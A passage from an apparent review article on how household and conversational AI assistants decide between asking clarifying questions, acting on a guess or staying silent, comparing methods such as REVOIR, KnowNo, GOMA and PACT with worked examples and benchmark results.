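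Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' other test, in which a simulated user asks an ambiguous factual question, gives a cleaner comparison of value and entropy. They compared REVOIR with an entropy version that differs only in choosing questions by how much information they provide. Using a small Llama model, REVOIR scored 0.54 out of 1 for correct answers with about three questions per conversation, while the entropy version needed about five to do as well. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.49. Choosing questions by value mainly reduced the number of questions and improved the answers only slightly.

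Longer reasoning didn't have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini only reasoned before each turn, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, however, did better than every question-asking method by answering several interpretations at once, the conversational equivalent of handing over the plates. The scoring didn't penalize the extra length.

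REVOIR's simulations also take time to compute. In the factual test, it used four to eight times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as a model that reasoned and then asked or answered. On ADAPT, it considers three questions at each turn and up to six possible sets of preferences for each question. For every combination, it simulates an answer, writes a cooking plan and judges the result. That delay may be acceptable before breakfast, but a partner in the middle of a task will not wait long for the assistant to decide whether to speak.

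### When a correction is cheaper than a question

A question interrupts the partner every time, including when the assistant's guess was right. If the assistant acts on its guess, the partner has to say something only when it is wrong. REVOIR includes this possibility by adding a second part to the value of acting:

value of acting = value of the action now + chance of a correction × (value of acting after it − cost of the correction)

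It sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the weight of the most likely hypothesis, which would be 0.5 in the running example.

Suppose the assistant takes two plates and sets off for the kitchen table in full view of its partner. If the partner wants them on the coffee table, they say so. This takes them one step, and the detour delays the plates by two, so the help is worth 7 steps instead of 10. If the forks are going into the dishwasher, the partner says "no plates", which wastes one step. On average this is worth

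0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 − 0.2 × 1 = 6.9 steps

which is better than asking or watching. But it depends on the partner noticing in time. If they don't, the plates end up in the wrong place and they lose eight steps. With n as the chance that the partner notices and speaks up, the value is 1 + 5.9n. Acting first beats asking if n is above about 0.68, and it beats handing the plates over if n is above 0.58.

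In the factual test, REVOIR adapted to users who could correct it. With the small Llama model and the largest word budget, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when users couldn't correct it. When they could, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. The total number of questions and corrections rose from 9.1 to 10.2 for the version that chose questions by entropy, and from 3.8 to 5.1 for the model that simply reasoned. REVOIR's total also rose slightly at the tightest budget, from 1.9 to 2.2.

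These corrections came from a language model playing the user. People who read a sample of the conversations agreed with the simulated user in only 8 of the 18 cases where it had rejected the final answer. Real partners may let more mistakes pass, which saves them effort, but the assistant may then take their silence as approval.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test corrections in the household task. A wrong answer in a conversation leaves the world as it was, whereas many household mistakes don't:

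- Some can't be undone, such as blending the tomato, pouring milk over cereal that someone wanted dry, or throwing out leftovers.
- Some do their damage before anyone can object. A metal bowl in the microwave is one example.
- Some happen out of sight, as when the assistant moves things while its partner is in another room.
- Some lead an easy-going partner to change their own plan, so the assistant never hears that it was wrong.

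When an action is hard to undo, the assistant should ask first or choose a safer action. Often it can split the task. For example, it can bring a tomato to the counter without asking, since the partner can easily send it back, and ask only before blending it.

### KnowNo: asking often enough to limit errors

To calculate the value of a question, someone has to say how good or bad each result would be. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoided this by letting the user choose an acceptable rate of failure instead. In their standard example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

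1. A language model proposes four possible next steps and labels them A to D. KnowNo adds a fifth option, E, for anything not on the list.
2. The model chooses among the letters as in a multiple-choice test. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. KnowNo removes every option with a score below a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose between them.

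The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The researchers collect example scenes and label the correct option in each. If they have 400 examples and want 85% success, conformal prediction sets the cut-off at the highest score that at least 341 of the correct options reach, slightly more than 85%. KnowNo then lowers the cut-off a little, which keeps more options, in case the examples happen to be unrepresentative.

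The guarantee limits errors even when the model's scores are inaccurate, but it doesn't limit how often the robot asks questions. If the model is overconfident and often gives the correct option a low score, the cut-off falls, more options remain, and the robot asks more. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM 2, with the weaker GPT-3.5, planning success stayed on target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

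In the forks example, suppose the scores match the assistant's belief: 0.5 for taking plates to the kitchen table, 0.3 for the coffee table and 0.2 for leaving them in the cupboard. A cut-off of 0.25 keeps both tables, so the robot asks which one. A cut-off of 0.35 keeps only the kitchen table, so the robot takes the plates there, although that is worth much less than handing them over. The cut-off ignores how long a question takes and how much harm a mistake would do. At 0.25, the robot would ask even if the question took ten steps, and it would use the same cut-off for a pan of hot soup.

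### What KnowNo guarantees

The guarantee is that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks, on four conditions:

- The new scenes come from the same mix as the examples. A robot calibrated in one family's kitchen has no guarantee in another's.
- The person answers correctly. Horvitz's thresholds for asking rest on the same assumption in their simplest form.
- The robot's description of the scene includes the relevant objects.
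- The robot can physically carry out whatever it chooses.

The promised success rate is also an average, so a robot that meets an 85% target could succeed on nearly all clear requests and fail on most unclear ones.

Tasks with several steps complicate the first condition, because what the robot does now affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score any correct step received. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still considers the underlying statistical assumption less plausible for such tasks.

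In 2023, Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target task success rate of 85%. The robot put objects in drawers, sorted waste and handled requests like the one about the bowl.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Adds options until their scores reach a set total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

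KnowNo met the target for plans but missed it for finished tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It asked less often than the simpler rule that had the same planning success. But it still asked in two thirds of cases, much more often than most partners would put up with while cooking.

### Later tests and repairs

The approach did much worse on harder kitchen instructions. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there is also a glass one. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, the newest from 2024. A robot using these methods typically either always asked or never asked, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. In most cases, a model that simply labelled its own answer "certain" or "uncertain"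 was better at identifying the intended action.

On Ren's original tasks, Ivanova and colleagues got a success rate of 79% with help in 80% of cases. They consider this consistent with the first results, so a failure to reproduce KnowNo doesn't explain its results on their own benchmark. They suspect that the original tasks, with one step and three or four objects, were too simple and too alike. Their benchmark also separates ambiguities that a robot should ask about, such as which mug someone prefers, from those it should settle by common sense, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

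Other researchers have tried to reduce needless questions by improving the scores before calibration. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the language model reason about its own uncertainty first, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model so that fewer options pass the cut-off. Both report that their methods need less help than earlier ones.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption that a robot can do whatever it chooses. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and uses a model that understands images and text to judge which results fit the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If one result passes the cut-off, the robot acts, and if several do, it asks. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to guide its arm and learns from the correction. In a task with a cup and two bins, people controlled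 the arm about 6% of the time, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit. These figures count each question as one step of human effort.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the scores became more reliable when the model first listed what the person might mean. When told to use the hole on "my dominant-hand side", for example, it considered both a left-handed and a right-handed person. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the robot often judged everything ambiguous and asked nearly every time. More reasoning had the opposite effect in REVOIR's factual test, so reasoning evidently doesn't reliably push models towards either asking or acting.

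*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026), the newest version of the approach, calibrates on the outcome of the whole task. It runs complete tasks with different thresholds for requesting help and measures how often the robot fails. This captures small early doubts that cause problems several steps later. But it still counts only success and failure, so a plate on the wrong table counts the same as a broken one.

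## Choosing what to ask and learning to ask less

An assistant that decides to ask must still choose a question, and a poor choice can be worse than saying nothing. The table compares three questions that each take three of the partner's steps.

| Question | Best help after each answer | Expected steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| "Where shall I put the plates?" | Either table (0.8): put them there, +10. "I don't need any" (0.2): 0 | 0.8 × 10 − 3 = **5.0** |
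| "Is this for the kitchen table?" | Yes (0.5): put them there, +10. No (0.5): hand them over, +2.8 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.8 − 3 = 3.4 |
| "Are you setting a table?" | Yes (0.8): hand them over, +6. No (0.2): 0 | 0.8 × 6 − 3 = 1.8 |

If the answer isn't the kitchen table, the assistant updates its belief to 0.6 for the coffee table and 0.4 for the dishwasher, so handing the plates over is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 steps. If the partner says they are setting a table, the kitchen table is still only 62.5% likely, so the assistant hands the plates over, as it would have without asking.

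Handing over the plates without asking is worth 4.4 steps, so only "Where shall I put the plates?" is worth asking, because each answer tells the assistant what to do. The other two questions are worth less than 4.4 steps even with a follow-up. Asking "Which table?" after a yes raises the value of "Are you setting a table?" from 1.8 to 2.6, and asking about the coffee table after a no raises the value of the kitchen-table question from 3.4 to 3.5.

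Yes-or-no questions are often quicker to answer, which could change the ranking. Asking about the kitchen table would be better than handing the plates over if it took less than two steps, and better than asking the open question if it took less than 1.4.

### Intention, task or object

An assistant can ask about the partner's overall intention, a particular task, or a single object or place.

| Level | Example | When it helps most | What can go wrong |
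|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | "What are you making?" | Early on, when one answer can settle many later choices | The answer may not show what to do next |
| Task | "Shall I lay the table?" | The intention is clear but the assistant's share of the work isn't | The assistant may have to ask again for the next task |
| Object or place | "Which glasses do you want?" | The assistant is about to fetch or put down something | The answer is useless if the assistant has the wrong intention in mind |

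In the running example, "What are the forks for?" is as useful as "Where shall I put the plates?" if the partner's answer names a table. If the partner just says "Dinner", the assistant still doesn't know where to put the plates.

Patel, Prakash and Chernova found in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) that the best level of question depends on what the robot is uncertain about. Their system, SLaTe-PRO, learns a household's routines and predicts which objects people will move in the next half hour, so a robot can fetch them beforehand. It learned from 60 days of activity in each of three simulated households and was tested on another ten days. With each prediction it could ask one question, either about an activity ("Will you be having dinner soon?") or about an object ("Will you have cereal for breakfast today?"). It asked only if it expected the answer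 to reduce its uncertainty by more than a set amount.

Asking questions raised the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.57 to 0.60. The score rose more for objects that people used at irregular times, from 0.43 to 0.49. When the system could ask only about activities, or only about objects, the score for these irregularly used objects reached 0.46, so half of their gain depended on being able to choose between the two kinds of question.

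SLaTe-PRO asked a question with about 18% of its predictions. At one prediction every ten minutes, that would be about 17 questions in a 16-hour day, which is a lot for such a small improvement.

It also sometimes chose the wrong level. If it was too sure that someone was about to have breakfast, and the person said they wouldn't need cereal, it might predict oatmeal when they weren't having breakfast at all. But if the robot asks only about the activity, it has to guess which breakfast the person wants.

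### Asking for help with something the robot can't do

A robot may not know what its partner wants, or it may know exactly but be unable to do it, perhaps because a lid is too tight or a chair is in the way. Researchers often call asking in either case "asking for help". KnowNo, for instance, counts a question about which bowl someone meant as a request for help. But to decide whether to ask about a goal, the assistant needs the probabilities of the partner's possible goals, whereas the decision to ask for practical help depends on how likely the assistant is to manage alone and how likely the partner is to solve the problem.

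Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a four-legged Spot robot to take both of these into account. The robot explored an outdoor area while a person supervised it on a map. When it got stuck, the person could mark a point for it to walk to. Meanwhile, the person had to check photographs of objects the robot had found.

The robot learned from 134 simulated runs when to call for attention. Twenty people then each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts and one with alerts from a fixed rule. The fixed rule triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground in 10 seconds.

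| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy sent fewer alerts, and more of them led to progress. It mostly asked when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person could probably help. Supervisors found the condition without alerts the most tiring, since they had to keep checking on the robot themselves. Their trust in the robot and their ratings of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly between conditions.

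These people's job was to supervise, and they could help with a click. A partner who is frying onions would have to leave the stove to free a robot from behind a chair, so a household robot should try harder to recover before it asks. Waiting may help a robot that is unsure of its partner's goal, because the partner's next moves may reveal it, but when the robot is stuck, waiting mainly shows whether it can free itself.

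### Messages that change the plan

Sometimes the assistant knows something the partner needs. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, built an assistant that can share a fact about the home, ask for one, or say nothing. At each step, GOMA works as follows:

1. It estimates the partner's goal from their actions and requests.
2. It estimates what the partner believes about the home, based on what they have seen and heard.
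3. It predicts the partner's plan as things stand, and again as if the partner had learned one fact that the assistant knows.
4. It does the same for its own plan, imagining that it has learned a fact the partner may know.
5. It sends the message with the highest value, or none if no message has a value above 0.

The value of a message is the change it makes to a plan, minus the cost of speaking:

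value of a message = KL(plan with the fact, plan without it) − cost of speaking

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the partner needs plates and is 90% likely to look in the cupboard and 10% likely to look on the coffee table, where the plates are. If hearing where the plates are would reverse these probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 9 − 0.1 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. Telling the partner where the salmon is would not change the plan, so the message would have a negative value and GOMA would not send it.

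A message can change a plan a lot but save few steps. If the plates were in the next cupboard, the divergence could still be 2.5 bits, but the message would save only a step or two. GOMA also can't ask what the partner wants, because all its messages are about the state of the home.

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in 25 VirtualHome scenarios, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge, in which neither the assistant nor its partner could see the whole home. The partner and GOMA finished in 20.1 steps on average, a 55.8% speedup over the partner alone and significantly better than with any other assistant. CoELA, a language-model agent from 2023, sent about three messages per task, mostly about its own progress. An assistant that shared facts at random sent 5.4 messages per task, most of them irrelevant, but still did slightly better than a silent assistant because it occasionally mentioned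 something useful.

The assistant that shared random facts lost its small advantage with real people. Twelve participants each did one task alone and one with each of the four assistants. They stopped paying attention to this assistant and rated it as communicating more than necessary. GOMA had the best ratings on all four questions: whether the assistant was helpful, understood the goal, communicated usefully and talked too much. Participants thought only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals in the same way. A well-chosen message evidently also shows the partner that the assistant has understood the goal.

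Routine updates can be unhelpful, as a test in the cooking game Overcooked shows. The cooks worked in separate rooms and had to finish hot ingredients at about the same time. Ying and colleagues added up steps, messages and penalties for cold food, so lower totals were better. GOMA's total was 58.1, compared with 65.1 for a silent assistant and 72.0 for one that reported every finished subgoal and regularly asked about progress.

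### Asking over several days

An assistant that stays in one home can ask about something once and use the answer again later. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, test whether a robot can learn to ask less as it gets to know someone. Each simulated day has 12 one-hour steps, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. In each hour, the robot does the following:

1. It sees part of what the person is doing and proposes several intentions, using the time of day and its record of earlier days.
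2. It decides whether to ask about the intention. If it asks, the true intention replaces its guesses.
3. It proposes tasks that would serve that intention and decides whether to ask about those. An answer supplies the right tasks and objects.
4. It acts, then records what it saw, guessed, asked, heard and did.

A daily budget limits the number of questions the robot can ask. The robot decides only when to ask and at which level, not how to phrase the question. For example, the prompt for the simpler policies has it ask "What is your true intent?", which few people could answer usefully while cooking.

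The tests used five simulated homes and ten simulated people, each with a personality profile and a daily routine. A language model wrote what each person did from hour to hour. In checks of this method, a classifier told the people apart by their intentions 99.5% of the time, and real participants recognized the same simulated person across different activities 76.4% of the time. These checks suggest that the routines are distinct and consistent, but they don't cover how people answer questions, and the simulated people always answered fully and correctly.

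In the easier tasks, each intention involved moving three objects, and the robot saw the first move along with a written description. In the harder tasks, each intention had five parts that were less predictable, and the robot saw only a video of the first part. The person and the home either stayed the same or changed from day to day.

| Policy | How it decides | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| No-Ask | Always acts on its guess | Usually less accurate than the policies that could ask |
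| ASK-ZeroShot | One prompt to a language model | Asked often without a matching gain |
| ASK-FewShot | The same prompt with two examples | Asked most often; accurate about tasks, weaker on intentions |
| ASK-ToT | Scores several lines of reasoning, using about 13 model calls per decision | Often asked little at first and more later |
| ASK-ProactiveCoT | Works through two smaller questions first | Seldom asked and gained little |
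| ASK-UoT | Runs the checks it expects to reduce its uncertainty most | Seldom asked; efficient on some days, less accurate overall |
| ASK-SFT | Learns from labels that show when a question was needed | Varied widely between settings |
| ASK-L2D | Learns to weigh the cost of asking against the cost of an error | Accurate with fewer questions |
| ASK-RL | Learns from rewards | Accurate with fewer questions |

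ASK-FewShot's accuracy came largely from the number of questions it asked. In this simulation, an answer about the task gives the robot the right action, so any policy becomes more accurate by asking more. Suppose a robot guesses correctly 40% of the time. If it asks in a random 80% of the hours, it will be right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88% of the time. If it asks only in the 60% of hours when its guess would be wrong, it will always be right and will ask a quarter fewer questions. ASK-FewShot also inferred intentions less well, which fits this explanation, because its many questions about tasks corrected single actions without improving its estimate of what the person was trying to do. He and colleagues therefore also compare the policies by Clarification Utility, a score that lowers accuracy according to the number of questions asked.

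ASK-L2D uses nearly the same rule as Horvitz's assistant. It asks when its estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalties were three steps for a question and eight for an error, the cut-off would be 0.375.

ASK-RL learns from four rewards, where c is the cost of a question:

| | The guess was right | The guess was wrong |
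|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Asks first | −c | 1 − c |

If p is the probability that the guess is right, acting is worth 2p − 1 on average and asking is worth 1 − p − c. The robot should ask when p is below (2 − c) ÷ 3, which is 0.6 if c is 0.2. The person gets the right help after any question, but the robot gets no credit for asking if its guess was already right. If every question earned 1 − c, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.9, for the same c. A low question rate in ASK-RL therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose to score questions.

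ASK-RL and ASK-L2D often asked many questions at first and fewer later, as their record of the person grew. But at the end of each day, a judge with access to the person's true needs graded the robot's guesses, including those it hadn't asked about, and the trained policies learned from the grades. In a real home, a robot would get such feedback only when it asked or when someone corrected it, so it might take much longer to learn when it can stop asking.

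### Rewarding useful questions

REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, calculates the value of each question during the conversation and needs no training. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, instead trained a robot to ask good questions by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In their simulated task, someone asks for "the cup" in a home with several cups. The robot must search the rooms and can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

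The robot earned rewards for finishing the task, for completing intermediate steps and for each question that helped identify the right object. It lost points for taking time and for exceeding a limit on questions. By default, this limit was the smallest number of questions that could identify the object. A language model with access to the simulator's hidden information judged in advance which questions would be useful.

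The table shows how often the robot succeeded in new homes, and in new homes where the request was also ambiguous in ways it had not seen in training. The last two columns give the number of questions asked divided by the number needed.

| Method | Success, new homes | Success, new ambiguities | Question ratio, new homes | Question ratio, new ambiguities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for useful questions, steps and success | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
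| Rewards for steps towards the task | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Reward for success alone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Imitating about 40,000 generated examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o using camera images, no training | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Rewarding only the final result taught the robot nothing, because it almost never succeeded by chance. Rewarding progress towards the task led it to ask many questions but rarely succeed. The robot needed direct feedback on its questions, and even then it asked about two and a half times as many as necessary. When Ramrakhya and colleagues trained versions that were allowed more questions, those versions asked more and succeeded more often. A household could choose between these versions according to how many questions it will tolerate.

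Part of the difficulty was finding and recognizing the objects. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a complete written description of the home and a few worked examples, it succeeded about 95% of the time. When it had to explore the home to build that description, its success rate fell to 62% in new homes and 49% with new ambiguities.

### Repeated, leading and unanswerable questions

An assistant that keeps poor track of a conversation asks about things its partner has already settled. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Strangers to Assistants*, saw this in a snack-making task, where CoELA kept mentioning cream buns and chips to the partner after it had fetched them.

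Before it speaks, their own system, FAMER, briefly lists the goals the partner has confirmed, the preferences it has inferred and what is still uncertain. It then asks only about what is uncertain. The partner, played by a language model, wanted two or four items from a list and at first gave only hints, such as wanting something crunchy. FAMER found all the items without mistakes in nearly every episode and exchanged far fewer words with the partner than CoELA did. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed this review.

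FAMER often asks about a specific item, such as "Is cupcake what you want?" This works with a simulated partner instructed to confirm correct guesses and point out wrong ones, but real people may agree with a suggestion to be polite or to end the conversation. In the running example, if one in three partners who are setting the coffee table answered yes to "Is this for the kitchen table?" because they don't mind much, the value of the question would fall from 3.4 steps to 2.0. "Where shall I put the plates?" avoids this problem because it doesn't suggest an answer.

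An assistant may ask about something the user hasn't decided yet. One household in the SLaTe-PRO study watched television at random times, and an earlier prediction system asked every afternoon whether they would need the remote control, which people who watch on impulse can't say in advance. SLaTe-PRO didn't ask and only put the remote away afterwards, which saved its questions for things people do plan, such as dinner. But in the test both systems always received a correct answer, so the scores don't show how much harm a reply like "maybe" would do.

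### When a remembered answer is out of date

Asking is more worthwhile when the assistant can reuse the answer. Suppose the partner says they are setting the kitchen table, and the next evening the assistant gives that table a probability of 0.9 and the other two goals 0.05 each. Taking the plates straight there is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 steps, compared with 4.4 for handing them over under the original belief. Asking again would be worth only 6.5, so it makes sense to ask more in the first few days, as PACT's trained policies did.

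The saving may be smaller than it looks if teaching the robot takes a long time. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots that learn about people's belongings, cites an experiment in which a robot learned better when it asked questions, but people did not spend significantly less time teaching it.

A stored answer can also become outdated. If the partner's routine has changed and the probabilities are back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, taking the plates to the kitchen table is worth 1.0 step and asking is worth 5.0. Compared with asking, relying on the old answer therefore gains 1.7 steps if the routine still holds and loses 4.0 if it doesn't. The assistant should ask again once the chance of a change exceeds about 30%. If 5% of routines change each week and the assistant has no other evidence, it reaches that point after seven weeks.

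An assistant that stores answers as fixed rules can't make this calculation. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a household robot that interviews its user within a message limit and is instructed not to repeat itself. A language model then turns the conversation into a list of rules, such as the prompt's example, "Always serve drinks cold, never hot". This prevents repeated questions, but a rule learned in July may be wrong in December. Storing the date and circumstances with each answer would let the assistant judge whether it still applies.

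Most of these tests provide little evidence about answers that go out of date. SLaTe-PRO's simulated households never change their routines, and FAMER's partner keeps the same preferences in all three episodes. PACT comes closer because the person or home can change from one day to the next, and He and colleagues found that the robot's history was less reliable when this happened. In a shared home, the assistant therefore has to remember who gave each answer, because one person's habit of eating at the coffee table is poor evidence of where someone else wants their plates.

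## Testing an assistant's decisions

A test of an assistant's judgment needs some episodes where the assistant can learn the goal only by asking and others where the goal is obvious from the start. Otherwise, an assistant can do well by always asking or always acting. The test also needs a log detailed enough to show why a choice went wrong.

### A test procedure

1. Write episodes in which the partner's goal becomes clear early, late or never. With the forks, the partner's first step might lead towards one table, the tables might stand side by side so that only the last steps differ, or the partner might put the forks down and answer the phone.
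2. Include episodes in which the right choice is to do nothing, because the partner is loading the dishwasher or already has the plates in hand.
3. Run every episode with the assistant, then again with no assistant, one that always acts on its best guess, one that always asks first, and an oracle assistant.
4. Log every action, pause, question and answer, along with the assistant's belief at that moment and the value it gave to each option.
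5. Repeat the episodes with partners who behave differently, and finally with real people.
6. Report each type of episode separately before averaging.

In the running example, which assistant saves the most steps on average depends on the choice of episodes. The table shows these averages, using the same probabilities for the three goals as before. "Late" means that the partner's second move settles the goal, and "never" means that nothing settles it while help is still useful.

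| Assistant | Clear early | Clear late | Never clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always acts on its best guess | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always asks first | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Waits until it is certain | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Oracle | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Scores are comparable only between assistants that start with the same knowledge. Testing one assistant at all three of Patel and Chernova's levels (reactive, collaborative and unprompted) would show how much its score drops when it does not know the goal, and how much when it does not know the partner's next move.

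### What each measure can miss

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | Steps alone ÷ steps together, minus 1 | A few very bad episodes, and lost attention |
| Needless changes to the home | Objects out of place at the end that the goal didn't require anyone to move | Objects that the assistant moved and put back, and whether anyone minds |
| Repair steps | Partner steps spent undoing the assistant's work, or finding and carrying back what it moved | Mistakes that the partner puts up with |
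| Blocked steps | Steps spent waiting for a space or object the assistant is using, plus detours | Partners who have learned to keep clear |
| Share of help accepted | Helping actions the partner accepts ÷ all helping actions | Help the assistant never gave, and partners who accept out of politeness |
| Questions per task | Questions ÷ tasks | How hard each question is to answer and what it interrupts |
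| Partner's own rating | A survey after each task | Whether the work was fast or correct |

*PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of household tasks, shows that a single measure can mislead. In its study, 129 people controlled a character in a simulated home, working alone, with another person, or with one of two robots guided by language models. One robot used a large model with a prompt, and the other used a small model trained on the large model's successful runs. The speedups below are calculated from average step counts.

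| Team | Steps | Speedup | Work done by the robot or second person | Actions that made no progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | | | 9% |
| Two people | 2,370 | 0.29 | 59% | 15% |
| Person and large-model robot | 4,268 | −0.29 | 16% | 12% |
| Person and small-model robot | 3,443 | −0.12 | 26% | 13% |

Both robots took over part of the work but still slowed people down. The two people working together wasted the most actions yet finished first, so ranking the teams by wasted actions would have been wrong. The models date from 2024, so the figures are better evidence about how to measure performance than about how well current robots perform.

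Partners should answer more than one question when they rate an assistant. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop and then rated an AI agent. The survey asked separately about the number of questions, the effort of answering them, efficiency, the flow of the conversation and willingness to use the agent again. These ratings were largely unrelated to the result of an automatic check of whether the agent had done the task. *GAUGE* (2026) likewise found that approval of an agent, including approval by a panel of people, didn't track its success. A household test therefore has to record both the partner's ratings and whether the assistant did the task.

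People may find it easier to compare two assistants than to score one. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), each participant played a round with each of two planning agents, then chose the one they preferred and explained why. The agents came from a set of five that followed different rules, such as not interfering with what the person was already doing.

### A good average with terrible episodes

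Suppose a partner needs 40 steps to do each of ten tasks alone. One assistant reduces every task to 30 steps. Another reduces eight tasks to 25 steps but keeps undoing the partner's work in the other two, which take 160.

| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total steps (400 alone) | 300 | 520 |
| Tasks slower than alone | 0 | 2 |
| Longest task | 30 steps | 160 steps |

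The erratic assistant makes the partner take 30% more steps overall, yet its average speedup is as good as the steady one's. This is because speedup has no upper limit but can't fall below −1. A task that takes four times as long scores −0.75, while one that takes a quarter of the time scores +3. Comparing total steps avoids this distortion, and counting the tasks that took longer than they would have without the assistant shows how often it did harm.

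*Habitat 3.0* (2023) describes a household simulator and tests robots that help someone move two objects. It measures relative efficiency, which is the number of steps the partner takes alone as a percentage of the number taken with the robot. Each robot worked with ten simulated partners, most of them unfamiliar. A robot that had trained with only one partner averaged 106%, with a spread of 34 percentage points, and made some partners much faster and others slower. One that had trained with three kinds of partner averaged 102%, with a spread of 15 points, and made most partners slightly faster. Since a household can't choose which kind of partner the robot will have, it might well prefer the second robot despite the lower average.

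The same pattern occurs in Patel and Chernova's results. SLaTe-PRO, the routine-learning robot, saved people 2.1% of their actions on average across three households, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. With that mean and standard deviation, at least one of the three values must be negative, so the robot made extra work in at least one home.

### Whether the help was needed

An assistant shouldn't aim for speed when helping people who would rather do what they can themselves. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants with a simulated partner with disabilities, who may be unable to reach a high shelf, lift something heavy or open an appliance. The assistant has to infer the partner's goals and limits. If the partner can't open the microwave but can manage everything else, the ideal assistant opens it and leaves the rest to them.

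Two of the measures are new:

helping necessity = subgoals the assistant completed that the partner could not have ÷ all subgoals the assistant completed

helping rate = times the assistant helped when needed ÷ times the partner needed help

Necessity is the share of the assistant's completed subgoals that the partner could not have managed. If the assistant completes four subgoals and the partner could have managed three of them, necessity is 0.25. It is low for an assistant that takes over. The helping rate measures how often the partner gets help when needed. If the partner needed help twice and got it once, the rate is 0.5. An assistant that holds back has a low helping rate. Goal-conditioned success is the share of all the task's subgoals completed by either of them, so it gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

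During training, the assistant earned 20 points for completing a subgoal but lost 30 if the partner could have completed it alone, so unneeded help scored a net −10.

| Assistant | Helping necessity | Helping rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the penalty in its final stage | 0.498 | 0.506 | 48.3% |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.455 | 0.496 | 48.8% |
| Planner that knows the true goal | 0.610 | 0.678 | 59.3% |
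| Planner with a random goal | 0.015 | 0.015 | 4.3% |

The penalty made the assistant help more selectively but hardly affected how many tasks the pair finished. The planner that knew the goal still failed in about 41% of tasks, so much of the difficulty was in carrying out the help within the 30-step limit. An oracle assistant is useful in a test partly because it separates this difficulty from that of inferring the goal.

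The necessity scores warrant caution. Several exceed the share of tasks completed, which is impossible under the published formula because it gives every failed task a 0. Cao and colleagues also left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the partner could have finished alone, so no test case required the assistant to leave the whole task to the partner. The 30-point penalty represents hurt feelings, which nobody measured because the partner was a planning program.

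By this standard, fetching plates for an able-bodied partner has a necessity of 0, however many steps it saves. Necessity suits an assistant meant to preserve someone's independence, while repair steps and speedup suit an assistant meant to save time.

### Accuracy and the price of a question

He and colleagues, whose robot learned over several days to ask less, proposed a score that combines correct help with the number of questions:

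Clarification Utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

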